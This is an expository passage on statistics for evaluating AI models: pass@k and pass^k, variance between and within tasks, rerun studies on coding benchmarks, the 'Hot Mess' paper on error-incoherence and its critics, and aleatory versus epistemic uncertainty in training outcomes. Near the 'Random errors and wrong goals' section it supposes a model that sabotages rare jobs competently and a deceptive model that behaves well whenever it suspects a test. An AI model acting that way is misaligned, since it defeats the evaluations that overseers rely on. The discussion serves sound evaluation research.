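A tester who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs pass@k, because an attacker can discard failed attempts. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had finished one of its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks to attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The estimate of the model's pass^3 is only 1 in 120, but the estimate of its pass@5 is 92%, so an attacker who could make five attempts would probably succeed. However, with only ten attempts, the interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65%, so pass@5 could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 99%.

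An attacker may be able to make far more attempts than a test includes. A model with a success rate of 0.005, like that of Codex on the hardest of the three problems, would fail ten attempts in a row 95% of the time, but an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. The unbiased estimate doesn't work when k is larger than n, so a tester has to rely on a bound. After ten failures in ten attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is still 26%. In real attacks, each failed attempt may also alert the defenders, which would limit the useful k.

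Like retries, pass@k is useful in ordinary work only if something can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of a system with an oracle, a perfect judge that picks the best sample. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick the best of 100. It solved 44.5% when they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, so most of the gain from repeated sampling depended on having the tests.

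An agent that acts without review needs a high pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish automation, where the agent's output takes effect directly, from augmentation, where a person checks it first. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The relevant k is the number of times the same kind of request will come up. If an agent has a 99% chance of handling each refund correctly, its chance of handling 100 refunds without a mistake is 37%.

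The choice of metric can also change how developers configure a model. Chen and colleagues found that, for a model with 679 million weights, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. Variation can lower pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed. In the earlier one-token example, the model is wrong 30% of the time under sampling but never with greedy decoding, so its pass^8 is 6% with sampling and 100% with greedy decoding. Published pass@100 and pass^8 scores for the same weights may therefore come from very different settings.

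### Errors in the test itself

Rare mistakes in a benchmark lower pass^k more as k grows. Shi and colleagues had two people check 194 conversations for mistakes by the simulated customer, such as inventing details that the agent needs to verify the customer's identity. Four conversations, or 2.1%, contained a mistake that could stop even a correct agent from succeeding. If such mistakes occurred at random and always caused a failure, a perfect agent would have a pass^4 of 92% and a pass^8 of 85%.

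The customer's behaviour varies even when it makes no mistakes, because a language model writes much of its part of the conversation. Repeated attempts at a τ-bench task therefore share the same goal but not the same text, and a failure may come from the customer's awkward phrasing rather than unlucky sampling by the agent. Real customers also phrase things differently, so this variation is realistic, but it means that pass^k on τ-bench doesn't measure the agent's randomness alone. This may partly explain why results were less uniform on these tasks than in METR's data. Repeated runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets, compared with 31% to 77% for the 13 agents on Princeton's page.

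Answer keys can be wrong too. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the 26 clean airline tasks describes known problems with the other 24 of the original 50. Some keys contained wrong passenger details, some required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to past dates. The best agent's accuracy was 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the clean ones.

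A wrong key like this can make a good agent fail on every attempt. That lowers pass@k and pass^k by the same amount and raises outcome consistency, because the agent seems to fail predictably. An ambiguous task can lower consistency if the agent guesses differently each time. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the two sets, all the agents were more accurate on the clean one, but only some were more consistent.

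Overly lenient tests mainly inflate pass@k, much as a judge's rare mistakes could inflate the figures of Angell and colleagues. If 1% of a model's wrong programs happen to pass the unit tests, the model has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 samples on a problem it can't solve. Chen and colleagues had an average of 7.7 tests per problem and did not write them to catch every mistake.

### Repeated attempts on a single trained model

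Like the rerun test, both metrics normally use a single set of weights, so they can't reveal differences between training runs. A tester with a good copy of System C would measure a pass^8 of 100% on the inputs that a bad copy can't handle. If the tester instead trained a new model for each of the eight attempts, the chance that all eight would succeed on one of those inputs would be 0.9⁸, or 43%.

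## How much of a model's error changes from run to run

A benchmark score depends on which questions the testers pick, and it also varies between runs on the same questions. Statisticians separate the two effects with the law of total variance. Researchers have used the same law to study whether advanced AI systems will fail at random or in consistent ways.

### Two parts of the variance

Suppose a tester scores each attempt at a question 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. If the question is a random draw from a large pool, and the model's attempt at it is partly random too, the variance of the score is

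Var(score) = variance over questions of p(x, w) + average over questions of p(x, w) · (1 − p(x, w))

The first part measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second is the variance among repeated attempts at the same question, averaged over questions. It is zero if the model either always fails or never fails each question. The two parts add up to R(1 − R), where R is the model's overall failure rate.

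The three agents that each solve 60% of their tasks show how the split can vary. The mixed agent solves half the tasks every time and the other half 20% of the time. Both groups' success rates are 40 points from the average, so the variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within tasks is 0 for the first group and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the second, which averages to 0.08.

If a test has n questions and the model attempts each one K times, the variance of the average score is

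(between-question part + within-question part / K) / n

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. The table gives the standard error in percentage points for a test of 500 tasks.

| Agent | Between tasks | Within tasks | Spread when rerunning the same 500 tasks | Standard error, 1 attempt per task | Standard error, 10 attempts per task |
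|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Erratic | 0 | 0.24 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Mixed | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

After a single run, all three agents have the same error bar. The predictable agent would get the same score on every rerun, but its score could easily differ by two points on another 500 tasks from the same pool.

### More questions or more reruns

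In 2024, published scores for language models rarely had error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to calculate them and how much repeated attempts at each question can narrow them. In one example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance of a single answer's score is then 1/12 from differences between questions plus 1/6 from randomness between attempts at the same question. Making two attempts at every question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

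Adding questions reduces both parts of the variance. For a fixed total number of attempts, the formula gives the smallest variance when each attempt uses a different question. Reruns are worthwhile when questions are scarce, such as when experts have to write them by hand.

The questions also have to be independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. For one such test, DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points when he accounted for this, compared with 0.44 when he treated every question as independent.

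Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In his example of true-or-false questions with one-token answers, greedy decoding makes the model get each question either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and reruns can no longer reduce any of it. Greedy decoding can also shift the average score, as in the earlier examples of one-token answers.

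To find out which of two models is better, testers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each question. Questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for others, so much of the variation between questions cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applied this method to HumanEval, OpenAI's benchmark of 164 Python problems. For models that solve about half the problems, unpaired scores must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With paired scores and enough reruns, a difference of 2 to 4 points is sufficient for typical pairs of models.

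Across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests, Wang found that the within-question part was usually the larger one after pairing. Reruns can therefore barely narrow the error bar for one model but greatly narrow the error bar for a comparison between two.

Reruns can't replace the other calculation, because they don't measure how much scores vary with the selection of questions. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but the selection of questions gives each score a standard deviation of about 5 points. Testers can ignore that variation only if they care only about the questions on the test, as with a driving exam whose questions are all public.

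### Ten runs of a coding benchmark

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' results change from run to run. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, with automated tests that check each repair. They ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass back the results. Each combination attempted the whole benchmark ten times at each of two temperatures, one of them zero, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

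The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. This gap tends to widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At temperature zero it was between 1.0 and 1.8, no smaller than with sampling.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens about a problem in Django, a web framework. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to one file and inserted new code in the wrong place. The second searched more widely and solved the problem.

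The results for pass@5 and pass^5 give the size of the within-task part. If q stands for p(1 − p), the gap between the two metrics is the average over tasks of

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5q(1 − q)

Since q is at most 1/4, its average lies between the gap (pass@5 minus pass^5) divided by 5 and the gap divided by 3.75. One agent, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Its within-task variance is therefore between 0.075 and 0.100, or 33% to 44% of the total variance of 0.226. For a stronger agent, Devstral-2 in the nano-agent scaffold, the share is 23% to 31%. For both agents, most of the variance in a single attempt's outcome came from differences between tasks.

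Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level requires 9 runs of each agent. Detecting a 1-point improvement requires 36, because halving the improvement quadruples the number of runs. Many published improvements are 2 or 3 points and are based on one run.

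These numbers are for a fixed set of 500 tasks. Thirty-six runs could show that one agent is a point better on those tasks, but not that it is better at repairing software in general. The spread between runs also depends on the models and the set-up, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to measure their own spread before trusting a gain of this size.

### Bias and variance in *The Hot Mess of AI*

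Hägele and colleagues applied a similar split to a question about AI safety. A common fear is that a very capable system will pursue a wrong goal consistently. The alternative they consider is that it will be a "hot mess", whose mistakes serve no goal at all. They divide a model's error on each question into two terms:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always repeats the same mistakes, and 1 if the model makes mistakes but its average answer to every question is right.

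The formula is simplest for coding tasks, where each unit test passes or fails. If a test fails with probability p, the average outcome misses the target by p, so the squared bias is p². The variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to p. Over many tests this gives

error-incoherence = average of p(1 − p) / average of p

Error-incoherence is the within-question part of the variance, from the law of total variance, divided by the failure rate rather than by the total variance. The predictable agent, which fails 40% of its tasks, has an error-incoherence of 0. The mixed agent has 0.08/0.4 = 0.2, and the erratic agent has 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. System A, with its fixed blind spot, has 0, and System B, which fails 1% of the time on every input, has 0.99.

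For multiple-choice questions, the measure also depends on which wrong answer the model gives. Suppose a model always gets a question wrong but picks evenly among the three wrong options. If error is the squared distance between the chosen option and the right one, a third of the error is variance, even though rerunning the model would show that p(x, w) is 1. Hägele and colleagues' main results for these questions use the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared distance, and they found similar patterns with both.

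Hägele and colleagues test one set of weights instead of retraining the model, so any error the model learned through bad luck in training counts as bias. A bad copy of System C always fails on the same 10% of inputs, so its error-incoherence is 0. Over many training runs, one in ten of them bad, the same measure would be 0.9. "Systematic" in this paper therefore means consistent for one trained model, and another training run with the same recipe might not produce the same mistake.

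The experiments, in the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tests were the difficult science questions of GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, SWE-bench, and questions about AI risk, such as how a model feels about being disconnected. Each model attempted every question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the attempts were three samples for each of ten sets of worked examples. Thirty attempts gave stable averages over a whole test, but not necessarily for a single question.

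### Reasoning length, model size and ensembles

Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by how many tokens a model used on average, or how many actions it took on coding tasks, and found a larger share in the groups with longer reasoning.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so this could be an effect of difficulty. But when attempts at the same question were split at the median length, the longer ones had clearly higher error-incoherence and about the same accuracy.

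Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning in itself therefore doesn't seem to make answers erratic. A model may reason longer on the attempts in which it wavers between answers, which would produce the pattern in the split even if the length did no harm.

On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. In all three families, larger models made fewer errors overall.

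Two other experiments linked greater capability to more incoherence. In one, the researchers trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. But the networks ran with greedy decoding from 4,096 starting points, so the variance must have come from the different starting points rather than from repeated attempts. This variance is therefore closer to input randomness than to sampling randomness.

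The other was an earlier survey in which some people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. The survey records the opinions of eleven people and provides little evidence about errors.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, as in the within-question part of Miller's formula, while the bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each made up half of the error at first, variance would make up 3% of the remaining error after averaging 32 answers. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo its actions and start again.

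### Criticism on LessWrong and the replies

The paper and its blog post drew strong criticism on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argued that the technical term "incoherence" misled readers. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, yet it is almost always right. Its incoherence therefore doesn't show that it would be unable to pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that gives the same output to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

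One member of the team accepted much of this in a reply, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and that something like "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The team member distinguished this from two properties that the paper had not studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

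RobertM also complained that the claims went beyond the data. The abstract reported that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but by his count incoherence stayed level or fell in most of the experiments on size. Another of the researchers disputed this count because incoherence rose in two of the three main experiments on size. However, those two are the survey and the small networks, which are the weakest evidence about language models. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data better.

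The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model generating text is a dynamical system, in which each state leads to the next by a rule, and hardly any possible dynamical systems steadily pursue one fixed goal. RobertM replied that hardly any of them produce grammatical English either, yet training achieves that. The researcher who defended the paper agreed and concluded that every useful property takes work to achieve. That makes the argument weak, because companies are working hard to make models that pursue long tasks effectively. The researcher answered that companies try to lower total error and do not aim for a particular split between bias and variance.

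*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* disputes the result on reasoning length. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out. The correlation between length and variation would still be real, but it would be weaker evidence about how models reason.

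A model can fail a hard question by giving the same wrong answer every time, as it would if it had learned a common misconception. Measurement was therefore needed to show whether errors on hard questions repeat, although another reader thought the finding obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes and mistakes are random.

Another objection was that the measure merges several kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier, act without looking up a fact it needed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. Repeating the instruction just before the decision might fix the first, and requiring the agent to ask for information before acting might fix the second. The objector proposed testing both changes but had not done so, and expected lost instructions to explain most of the rise with length. The criticism is fair, because a developer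 cannot work out from a variance share alone which of these failures to fix.

### Random errors and wrong goals

The best-supported finding is that, for models from 2025 on tasks with a known right answer, errors repeat less reliably on questions that take longer reasoning. Most errors may still repeat from run to run. For two other coding agents, dividing the within-task variance by the failure rate in Bjarnason and colleagues' results gives a rough error-incoherence of 11% to 15% for DeepSWE-preview and 15% to 20% for Devstral-2, so bias made up at least four fifths of their error. These figures are for whole tasks rather than single unit tests, and both models are weaker than the best of their time. Judging by the pass@5 results, once an agent had failed a task, the chance that four more attempts would all fail was about 72% for DeepSWE-preview and 65% for Devstral-2.

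Consistent errors can come from a lack of ability, so they are not evidence of a wrong goal. A model that can't read one file format will fail on it every time, and bias includes that failure along with any deliberate one. RobertM made this point about the small networks, whose bias came from lack of ability. Distinguishing inability from deliberate failure takes other evidence, such as whether the model succeeds at the same task under a different incentive.

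Random errors can also serve a goal. A model might sabotage one job in 1,000, chosen at random by sampling, and carry out each act of sabotage competently from start to finish. The failure probability p on any one job is 0.001, so error-incoherence is 1 − p = 0.999, almost the maximum, even though the behaviour within each sabotaged attempt is organised throughout. In its reply, the team set aside this consistency within a transcript.

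A deceptive model would be harder to classify. The researcher who defended the paper argued that such a model would show up as bias, because it would reliably produce an outcome that nobody wanted. That is true only if the model misbehaves during the test. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would add nothing to either term.

For an ordinary product, the measure is more directly useful because it shows how much of a model's error on a given set of tasks a developer could remove by averaging many answers. Averaging more answers would not remove the rest.

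## Is the outcome of a training run random or only unknown?

A model can make the same error on every attempt because of bad luck in training. In System C, one training run in ten produces a model that always fails on 10% of inputs. A risk analyst can treat the one-in-ten chance as aleatory, like the next roll of a die, or as epistemic, like a fact that nobody has checked yet.

### The case that the outcome is only unknown

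The epistemic argument is that a deployed model has one set of weights w, which ordinary use doesn't change, so its failure rate R(w) has a single value for a given operational profile. That value isn't random, even if nobody knows it, and more tests of the model give a more precise estimate of it. Uncertainty about the failure rate is therefore epistemic.

The starting assumption is false if a provider replaces the model without changing its name, or sends requests to several versions. Otherwise, the argument depends on the claim that an outcome is no longer random once it is settled. The blog post *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2019) quotes a survey article that says aleatory uncertainty generally relates to future events, and a finished training run is not a future event.

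### The case that the outcome is a draw

Some people have to decide before the weights exist. A regulator may have to approve a training method, and a hospital may sign a five-year contract for a model that its supplier will retrain every year. Neither can test the future models. Even if they knew everything about the current model, they could say only that each new System C model has a one-in-ten chance of being bad.

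Engineers reason this way about manufactured products. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* describes reliability, on a frequentist reading, as the long-run proportion of systems that meet a requirement when many systems with random dimensions and materials go into service under random loads. A training recipe is like a factory, and the models trained with it are like the factory's products.

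Choosing the seed in advance makes little difference. Even if a developer announces that the next run will use seed 42, nobody can work out the result without doing the training, and repeating the run with the same seed can produce a different model because of GPU rounding.

But the regulator doesn't know that the share of bad runs is one in ten, and uncertainty about that share is epistemic. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes models that keep the two kinds of uncertainty in separate layers. In its example, a structure fails when the load on it exceeds its strength. Strength is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, so the structure fails with probability 0.27%. If the engineer thinks the mean strength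 is equally likely to be 45, 50 or 55, the failure probability is 1.0%, 0.27% or 0.06% respectively, averaging 0.45%. The model puts variation in strength from one structure to the next in the aleatory layer and doubt about the mean in the epistemic layer.

A training recipe involves both kinds of uncertainty. Each run draws a model at random, which is aleatory uncertainty, and the share of runs that turn out bad is unknown, which is epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a developer starts with a uniform prior on that share and finds no bad model in three runs. The chance that the next run is bad is then 1/(3 + 2), or 20%. After ten good runs it is 1/12, or about 8%. More runs give a better estimate of the share, but the outcome of the next run is still random.

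### Whether the distinction is real

The word "epistemic" suggests that the label should depend on what somebody could find out. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, which is about engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. The regulator who decides before training and the customer who has the finished model can then correctly give the same 10% different labels. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen think the labels are useful because they show which uncertainties somebody could reduce.

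Other engineers describe the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty as a fact about the world. Li and colleagues define aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as one of the observer, and warn that mixing the two can bias an analysis.

In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US expert panel reviewing a method for assessing earthquake hazard is more sceptical. The method strictly separates the two kinds of uncertainty, but its designers concede that leading thinkers on probability believe there is only one kind, which comes from lack of knowledge. The panel considers a site in the eastern United States, where scientists know little about the faults. One model treats earthquakes as random events spread evenly over an area, and another includes an uncertain number of faults in uncertain places. Both give about the same average hazard, but the second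 has much more epistemic uncertainty. The panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

An analyst can also model System C's training either as a random draw with a one-in-ten chance of a bad result, or as a process in which certain unidentified starting weights lead to the bad result. Both models give an average failure rate of 1%.

Analysts also disagree about whether epistemic uncertainty should have probabilities at all. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the prominence of probability theory has blurred the difference between variability and lack of information. It attributes to Bayesians the claim that a single probability distribution can represent any uncertainty, whatever its origin. According to *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, many engineers think that epistemic uncertainty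 may need another method, though not everyone agrees. One alternative is to give only bounds. An analyst with no idea how many of System C's runs are bad would then put the model's failure rate somewhere between 0 and 10%. Li and colleagues note that interval methods have no built-in way to take account of new data, whereas Bayesian methods do. This is a serious drawback of interval methods for System C, where a few tests are very informative.

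### What fifty clean tests reveal

Suppose a customer has one model from System C's recipe and knows that one run in ten is bad. The customer tests it on 50 fresh inputs from the operational profile and sees no failure. A good model always passes this test, and a bad one passes with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is bad is now

0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ / (0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.06%

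A bad model fails on one in ten demands, so the chance of failure on the next demand has fallen from 1% to about 0.006%.

In System B, every input fails 1% of the time on every model. If a customer runs 50 tests, all of them will pass 61% of the time. A customer who already knows the failure rate learns nothing from this, because the next demand still fails with probability 1%.

| Clean tests so far | System C: chance that the model is bad | System C: chance that the next demand fails | System B: chance that the next demand fails |
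|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 0.37% | 1% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.06% | 0.006% | 1% |

A single failure in testing proves that a System C model is bad, which raises its estimated failure rate to 10%, but it gives no new information about System B.

A developer can use this to improve the recipe. If the developer runs 50 tests on every new System C model, discards any that fails a test and trains another, only about 0.06% of the released models will be bad. The same procedure would discard 39% of System B's models, and the models it kept would be no better than the ones it discarded.

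These results depend on how often bad models fail. If they failed on only 0.1% of inputs, 50 clean tests would lower the chance of having a bad model from 10% to 9.6%. The tests also have to include the kinds of input that cause failures, such as the swapped sentences on which McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed.

A real customer wouldn't know in advance that System B's failure rate is exactly 1%. Tests would help to estimate the rate, so the uncertainty about System B is partly epistemic too. But tests can't lower the rate, whereas in System C they can show that the customer's model never fails.

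### When the label changes a decision

The US national laboratory PNNL mentions a view among risk analysts that ambiguity about whether an uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic is unimportant if it doesn't affect the conclusions relevant to a decision. It doesn't affect them when someone uses an untested model only once, because the chance of a failure is 1% with either System B or System C. The earthquake panel gives the example of a coin toss. A rational person should be as willing to bet the moment before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, as the moment after it, when the coin has landed but nobody has looked.

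Over 50 demands on one model, Systems B and C both average half a failure. System B has a 39% chance of at least one failure, compared with 10% for System C, but a bad System C model will fail about five times. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other, and that analysts may overlook this if they misclassify the uncertainty. The dependence has wider effects when many users share the same weights.

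The label also matters when later evidence could force a change of plans. The panel reports that decisions should depend only on the average hazard if that average will stay constant over a project's lifetime, but that the possible changes matter too if it may not. An owner may have to strengthen a finished building at great expense if the estimated hazard rises above a legal limit, but gains little if the estimate falls. Suppose a company's contracts allow a failure rate of at most 2%. A product built on System B will always comply. With System C, there is a one-in-ten chance that the company will discover after release that its model fails on 10% of demands and has to be replaced.

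The classification can also distort a report of the risk. An analyst who treats the outcome of System C's training as random will report a failure rate of 1%, with no spread. An analyst who treats it as fixed but unknown will report a 90% chance that the rate is 0 and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is still 1%, but the median is 0. The panel found the same problem with earthquakes, where decisions based on the median depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of model, while the mean doesn't change. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* also cautions that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can lead people to misinterpret the bounds on a probability.

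### Deep ensembles

Machine-learning researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training the same network several times. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace this method, called a deep ensemble, to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell. The members have the same design and the same training data, but different seeds. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' predictions, and the disagreement between members serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty:

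disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. It is 0 bits when one answer has probability 1 and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Suppose every member gives an image a 50% chance of showing a cat. The average prediction and each member's prediction both have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0, and the method attributes all the uncertainty to the image. If half the members give 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but each member's entropy is only 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits.

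If an ensemble of System C models included a bad model, its members would disagree on the troublesome 10% of inputs. An ensemble of ten would have a 35% chance of containing no bad model. System A models would never disagree, because every run fails on the same inputs in the same way.

Disagreement between seeds therefore measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the recipe. The regulator would call that variation aleatory, while the literature on deep ensembles calls it epistemic.

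### What the seeds leave out

A new training run could differ in its data as well as its seed, and Jain and Bates compared the two effects. They imitated fresh samples of data by giving the training examples random weights, then trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset. They did this for four datasets, of which two contained everyday photographs, one contained 900 images of skin lesions and one contained news articles. On average, the uncertainty from the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the uncertainty from the seeds. Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data would.

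That comparison misses mistakes that every training run makes. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that existing methods are fundamentally incomplete for this reason, and because most capture only part of the variation between runs. They tested a ten-member ensemble on artificial data with a known true curve and known noise. In one region the curve was complicated and the data had hardly any noise. Regularisation, which keeps a network's function simple, prevented the networks from learning the curve there. The members all made similar mistakes, so the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low and the errors were counted as noise.

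To measure the variation between runs, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. The ensemble's disagreement captured only the differences between seeds, so it underestimated the full variation. All the other methods they tried also underestimated it, including ensembles trained on resampled data. They recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical work and assessing shared errors separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) notes that researchers disagree on whether an unsuitable model design counts as epistemic uncertainty.

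Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects to the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as well as to the estimates. A hidden switch might determine the answers to one kind of question, while all the training examples are of a second kind, whose answers are coin flips. More examples of the second kind would never reveal how the switch is set, but a single example of the first kind would. The uncertainty is epistemic because somebody who knew the setting would have none. Yet it doesn't fit the usual definition, under which more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty. Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data people can collect.

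Young also trained ensembles of eight small networks on a version in which the answer matches the switch 90% of the time. The uncertainty due to the switch stayed at 0.53 bits throughout training, while the ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 at the end. All eight networks had learned to predict 50%, the best possible prediction without knowing the setting. Someone who relied on disagreement would have concluded that the uncertainty was pure noise.

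For linear models with more weights than training examples, Young proves that disagreement between ensemble members depends on the size of the random starting weights. Doubling their typical size quadruples the variance between members, even though the training data are the same. Ensembles in practice lie between these two extremes, so it is hard to predict how far their disagreement will be from the true uncertainty.

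### A recorded sampling seed

Sampling seems to be the clearest case of chance unless the operator records the seed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes a similar point about a die roll, which has only aleatoric uncertainty if nobody gathers more information, but would have no aleatoric uncertainty if somebody could measure all the relevant physical quantities. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) discusses a coin toss in the same way and concludes that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unambiguous only within a model of analysis.

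Similarly, whether a sampled answer will be wrong is random before the software draws the seed, and only unknown once the operator has recorded the seed.

The label matters in practice if the operator uses the same seed for every request. Suppose a model gets a question wrong a quarter of the time, and a user asks it once a day for ten days. The chance of ten wrong answers is about one in a million with a fresh seed each time, but 25% with the same seed. The ten outcomes are then dependent because they share a fixed seed, which is the kind of dependence Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen describe.

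### A model retrained every month

If a company retrains a System C model from scratch every month, whether each month's model is bad is random until training ends and fixed afterwards. Over a year, the chance of at least one bad month is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Clean tests in June give no information about July's model, so the company has to test each new model. Running fifty tests a month and retraining after any failure would cut the chance of a bad month during the year to about 0.7%.

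If the recipe stays the same, so does the share of bad runs, and earlier models help to estimate it. With a uniform prior on that share and twelve good months, the chance that the next model is bad is 1/14, or 7%. But a company that retrains monthly probably does so because its data have changed, so the share may have changed too.

Many companies would repeat only the fine-tuning. Any blind spot from the original pretraining would then persist from month to month, and the company could treat it as one fixed unknown. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, models that shared a pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses even when their post-training seeds differed.

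### A frontier model trained once

Nobody is likely to repeat the pretraining of a leading language model, so a statement such as "this recipe had a 10% chance of producing a bad model" is hard to interpret. In *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to interpret a building's probability of failure. Frequentists understand it as the average number of failures observable in a group of similar structures, while Bayesians understand it as a degree of belief that reflects the decision maker's information. If a model is trained only once, there is no group of copies in which to count failures, so the 10% can only be a degree of belief, based on smaller models or the developer's earlier ones.

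If the suspected blind spot is large, this hardly matters. Fifty clean tests divide the odds of a 10% blind spot by 194, whatever the prior. A 50% prior probability of a bad model falls to 0.5%, and a 1% prior falls to 0.005%.

For rare failures, the prior matters much more. If a bad model fails on one input in a million, 300,000 clean tests lower a 50% prior only to 43% and a 1% prior to 0.7%. Two people who started with those priors would still disagree almost as much after the tests, and training more copies would not resolve their disagreement. They would need another kind of evidence, such as results from prompts designed to trigger the failure.

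## How each source enters a risk model

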